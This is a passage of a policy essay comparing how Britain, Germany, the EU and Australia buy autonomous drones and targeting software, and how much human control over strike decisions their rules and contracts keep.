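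But companies don't seem to have written the wider plan. The government's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 had recommended an immediate shift towards autonomy, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Major 5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*. The review also proposed the Digital Targeting Web. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, says the proposal had so little detail that many in industry were unsure what the web would contain. Vendors would have known if they had designed it. More than a year later, RUSI was still recommending that the ministry signal more clearly to companies what it wanted.

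The ministry says these investments will make the Army ten times more lethal. That could leave the people who approve strikes with less time for each decision. Suppose, as an invented example, that better drones raise the share of strikes that hit from 20% to 80%. The same number of strikes would then destroy four times as many targets, so the Army would need two and a half times as many strikes to destroy ten times as many targets. If the number of people approving strikes stayed the same, a decision that used to get 60 seconds would get 24. If the drones didn't become more accurate, the Army would need ten times as many strikes, and each decision would get six seconds.

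Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* argues that this kind of speed leaves people "merely rubber-stamping" what the machine produces. That description would usually be fair if an officer has six seconds, but it might not be if she has 24, the software shows her a clear picture, and she knows what it tends to get wrong. Asgard could also save most of its time elsewhere, for example by sending a drone's video to headquarters in seconds instead of minutes, which could leave the person approving the strike as much time as before. Whether Asgard reduces human control therefore depends partly on how much of the time saved comes from the "Decide" stage, for which the ministry hired 26 suppliers.

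### Three German drone makers and a spending cap

Germany ordered its first dedicated attack drones in 2026. On 25 February the budget committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, approved contracts of about €269 million each for two startups' drones, Helsing's HX-2 and Stark Defence's Virtus. The drones are for a German brigade stationed in Lithuania, according to DroneXL (2026). Janes (2026) reports that on 15 April the committee approved a third drone, the FV-014 from the established arms maker Rheinmetall.

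All three are loitering munitions, which fly to an area and wait there for a target. Such weapons "automatically propose strike targets to human operators" (Defense News, *Once reluctant Germany goes big on one way attack drones*, 2026). Because a person makes the choice, this allows more human control than an area-search drone does. However, the operator sees only the targets that the software has noticed.

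This arrangement works only while the drone has a link to its operator. If a jammer cuts the link after the drone has sent a target for approval, the drone can attack anyway, keep waiting or abort. Aborting needn't mean losing the drone, since the Virtus can return to its operator if it finds nothing to hit, according to The Jerusalem Post. The German contracts' requirements for this case matter more than a general promise of human control. In 2022, Germany and several other European states proposed at the UN to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control. It is unclear whether that ban would cover a drone that attacks when the operator doesn't respond to a request for approval.

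A nearby accident shows why a commander in Lithuania might want an approval step. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia instead. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military had discussed another theory, in which jamming disrupted the drones and they locked on to the Latvian facility by themselves. This theory is unproven, but a similar mistake near a German brigade could seriously harm the allied troops and civilians around it.

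Parliament imposed conditions on the purchase, but the reported conditions concern money. Procurement documents obtained by the Financial Times and described by DroneXL (2026) show how large the contracts could have become.

| Supplier | First order | Possible total before the vote | Cap set by the committee | Reduction in the possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsing | €269 million | €1.46 billion | €1 billion | 32% |
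| Stark | €269 million | €2.86 billion | €1 billion | 65% |

The ministry must also report to the committee before it buys more, according to Defence Industry Europe's *German parliament approves €540 million loitering munition systems procurement*. Grosswald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* reports that the Green party raised concerns about the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark. German politicians therefore looked closely at what the drones would cost and who owned the company. Pflueger (2026), a German critic of the purchase, complains that people argued about whether the drones worked, with hardly any political debate about such a fundamental change in weapons.

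In November 2025, Stark's Virtus failed in back-to-back live-fire trials watched by British and German evaluators. Stark still won a contract, so competition had not made reliability a condition of getting an order.

The German state deliberately created much of this competition. Andreas Schwarz, who handles defence budgets for the Social Democrats, told Defense News that parliament wanted to "treat everybody equally". With three manufacturers, Germany could later direct money to the most capable products. The effect on human control depends on whether "capable" includes an operator's ability to confirm a target and call off the attack.

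### Europe's rule on development money

The European Union has a more specific rule than Britain or Germany, but it covers funding rather than the use of weapons. The European Defence Fund pays companies in several member states to develop military technology together. The 2021 regulation that created the fund bars it from supporting lethal autonomous weapons that can strike humans without the possibility of meaningful human control over selecting and engaging targets. The fund can still support early warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

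The rule requires only that meaningful human control be possible, so a drone with an optional approval mode could qualify even if its buyer intended to leave that mode off. The rule also covers only strikes against humans, so the maker of a drone that attacks tanks could argue that its target is a vehicle, even though the strike will kill the crew.

The advantage of a funding rule like this is that no applicant can win the money by dropping a safeguard. But the rule doesn't bind companies that don't need the money. A startup with enough venture capital can develop an area-search drone without the fund and then sell it to a national government. Germany bought its loitering munitions with its own defence budget, so the fund's exclusion didn't apply.

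It is hard to tell whether the exclusion has changed any project. Companies that know the rule are unlikely to seek funding for something it forbids, so even an effective rule might produce no refusals. There might also be no refusals because companies never wanted to build such a weapon with European money. It is even less clear how far the exclusion extends to the EU's newer schemes for producing and buying weapons. It could matter more in those schemes, because they pay for equipment that soldiers will soon use.

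### Australia

Australia's two best-known autonomous programmes come from different kinds of vendor. Boeing, an established contractor, developed the Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside crewed aircraft. Anduril makes the Ghost Shark, a large uncrewed submarine.

Australian doctrine has a gap that would matter for an armed version of either. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, concludes that published doctrine doesn't yet set a standard for a commander who approves an AI-recommended strike when the whole process takes less than 90 seconds. A commander in that position can't know whether her superiors would blame her for trusting the software too readily or for overriding it and losing the target.

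Human approval for each attack would also be harder to get with the Ghost Shark than with the Ghost Bat. A pilot flying near a Ghost Bat could approve its shots over a short-range data link. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a submerged Ghost Shark would have to come up or raise an antenna to contact an operator, which could give away its position. A navy that wanted to attack with such a submarine would therefore have a reason to authorise targets before the submarine left port, even if its maker had no competitors.

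### The buyers compared

| Buyer | Official standard | Programmes and vendors | The operator's part | Change since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", with senior review of autonomous weapons | Drone Dominance and others; startups and established contractors | Varies; a person picks the target for most known munitions | New doctrine foresees AI initiating actions; White House ordered an update of the autonomy directive |
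| Britain | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Asgard; 26 suppliers, including Anduril and Helsing | Decides with the help of software | Minister wanted the option of removing the human; government promised a new AI policy |
| Germany | Favours outlawing weapons completely outside human control | HX-2 (Helsing), Virtus (Stark), FV-014 (Rheinmetall) | Chooses among targets the drone proposes | First purchase of attack drones, with spending caps |
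| European Union | No development money for weapons that strike people without the possibility of meaningful human control | European Defence Fund; groups of companies from several member states | Meaningful control must be possible | The fund's rule dates from 2021 |
| Australia | None published for approving strikes that AI recommends | Ghost Bat (Boeing), Ghost Shark (Anduril) | Unclear for armed versions | Defence strategy of 2026 stresses preparing for war |

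None of these governments is known to have repealed its standard after vendors began competing for its contracts. This is weak evidence that the standards restrain anyone, because most are too flexible for a purchase to violate. Carns, for example, called for removing the human and said in the same interview that he was following existing policy. A firmer rule, such as Astor's requirement that a person authorise every release, would be easier to test because a government would have to abandon it openly.

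Britain and Germany come closest to a fair comparison, since both expect to fight Russia and both buy from Helsing. The British minister, Carns, was more willing to let software choose targets, and Britain has more companies working on Asgard than Germany has drone makers under contract. The supplier-push explanation predicts this pattern, but the supplier counts are hard to compare because Asgard is mostly targeting software, which many firms can write, while the German contracts are for complete munitions. There is also no evidence connecting Carns's view to the number of British suppliers. Germany's history makes its politicians wary of new weapons, which could explain much of the difference.

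### Can one vendor sell different amounts of control?

A drone maker could easily sell the same aircraft to two countries with different software. One country's drone might wait for human approval before attacking, while the other's attacks any target of a permitted type. Each buyer's rule would then determine how much control its soldiers had. Public contract records don't show whether Anduril or Helsing does this. A buyer can at least choose a stricter mode than the seller promotes, as reportedly happened with Anduril's Altius.

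The buyer would also need to know whether the vendor had removed the area-search function or only hidden it. A software update could restore a hidden function, and an army under pressure could request that update by telephone. A European buyer without the Pentagon's rule on weapons that have both modes might never ask the vendor about the mode its crews don't use.

Large customers have more influence over the default. Cole and Wilkinson put Britain's planned spending on autonomous systems at more than $6.6 billion by 2030. The US administration asked for about eight times as much for its autonomous warfare group in a single year, though Congress may not provide it. A company selling to both would sensibly design its product for the Pentagon first. If the Pentagon wanted software that proceeds unless someone stops it, Britain might have to pay extra for a version that waits for approval. Britain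 could then end up with less human control even if no British official wanted that.

This differs from vendors competing to drop safeguards, and it might happen even with a single vendor. It could also increase human control, if the larger customer insisted on human approval and the smaller one didn't care. Cole and Wilkinson report that British policymakers already worry about dependence on American technology, including the risk that someone in the US could switch it off. The default settings on that technology deserve some of the same attention.

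Drone Wars UK named the Ghost Bat among the drones Britain might buy to accompany its future fighter. If Britain had bought it, researchers could have made a useful comparison of how two air forces handled weapons release on the same aircraft. The investment plan instead provides £300 million to start developing British autonomous jets, so the comparison may never be possible.

### Washington, Ukraine or the suppliers?

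Britain doesn't seem to have copied the American policy changes of 2026. Carns spoke in late May, before Trump ordered an update of the autonomy directive and before Bloomberg disclosed the new targeting doctrine. British officers may have heard about the doctrine privately, since the two militaries work closely together. But the 2025 defence review had already warned that Britain's competitors were "unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards" (quoted in *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity*, The Conversation, 2025). The White House made almost the same complaint about America's competitors a year later, and both governments may simply have been reacting to the same enemies.

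Ukraine's influence is much better documented. The British investment plan cites lessons from Ukraine throughout, and when Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, welcomed the drone contracts, he said the army was drawing on Ukrainian experience. In a lecture in London in December 2025, a senior British military official said machines were "already hunting humans on the battlefield in Ukraine". Other NATO members are also debating whether to relax their limits, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

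Ukraine's experience gives a strong reason to buy terminal guidance, but Ukrainian officials have said that people should keep making the decisions to engage. Carns was drawing on what he expected Britain's enemies to do. An allied army could copy Ukraine's success with jam-resistant drones and still require human approval to engage.

British software may soon incorporate some of Ukraine's choices more directly. On 24 August 2026 Burnham signed an agreement that makes Britain the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. The data should help software recognise Russian vehicles, which could reduce mistakes. But its labels will reflect Ukraine's war, so British commanders may need to check what they mean before relying on them elsewhere. A month later Burnham announced a partnership with the US on AI and autonomy, so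 American practice may now have more influence.

Suppliers probably influence the details more than the general direction. Carns gave his interview after a drone industry summit in Riga, and companies that work in Ukraine bring back accounts of what worked there, which usually include their own products. But such meetings are routine, and British and German officials could have learned about jamming directly from the Ukrainian army.

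Germany may eventually provide better evidence. Its framework agreements last seven years, suppliers compete for later orders, and the ministry must report to parliament before buying more. Researchers could compare the first drones, which propose targets to an operator, with the models the companies offer next. If Germany ever buys a drone that attacks without waiting for the operator's answer, they could check whether the idea came from a manufacturer's demonstration or from the ministry, perhaps after jamming defeated the existing drones in an exercise in Lithuania. The committee could make this comparison possible by requiring each report to state what the drone does when its operator doesn't reply.
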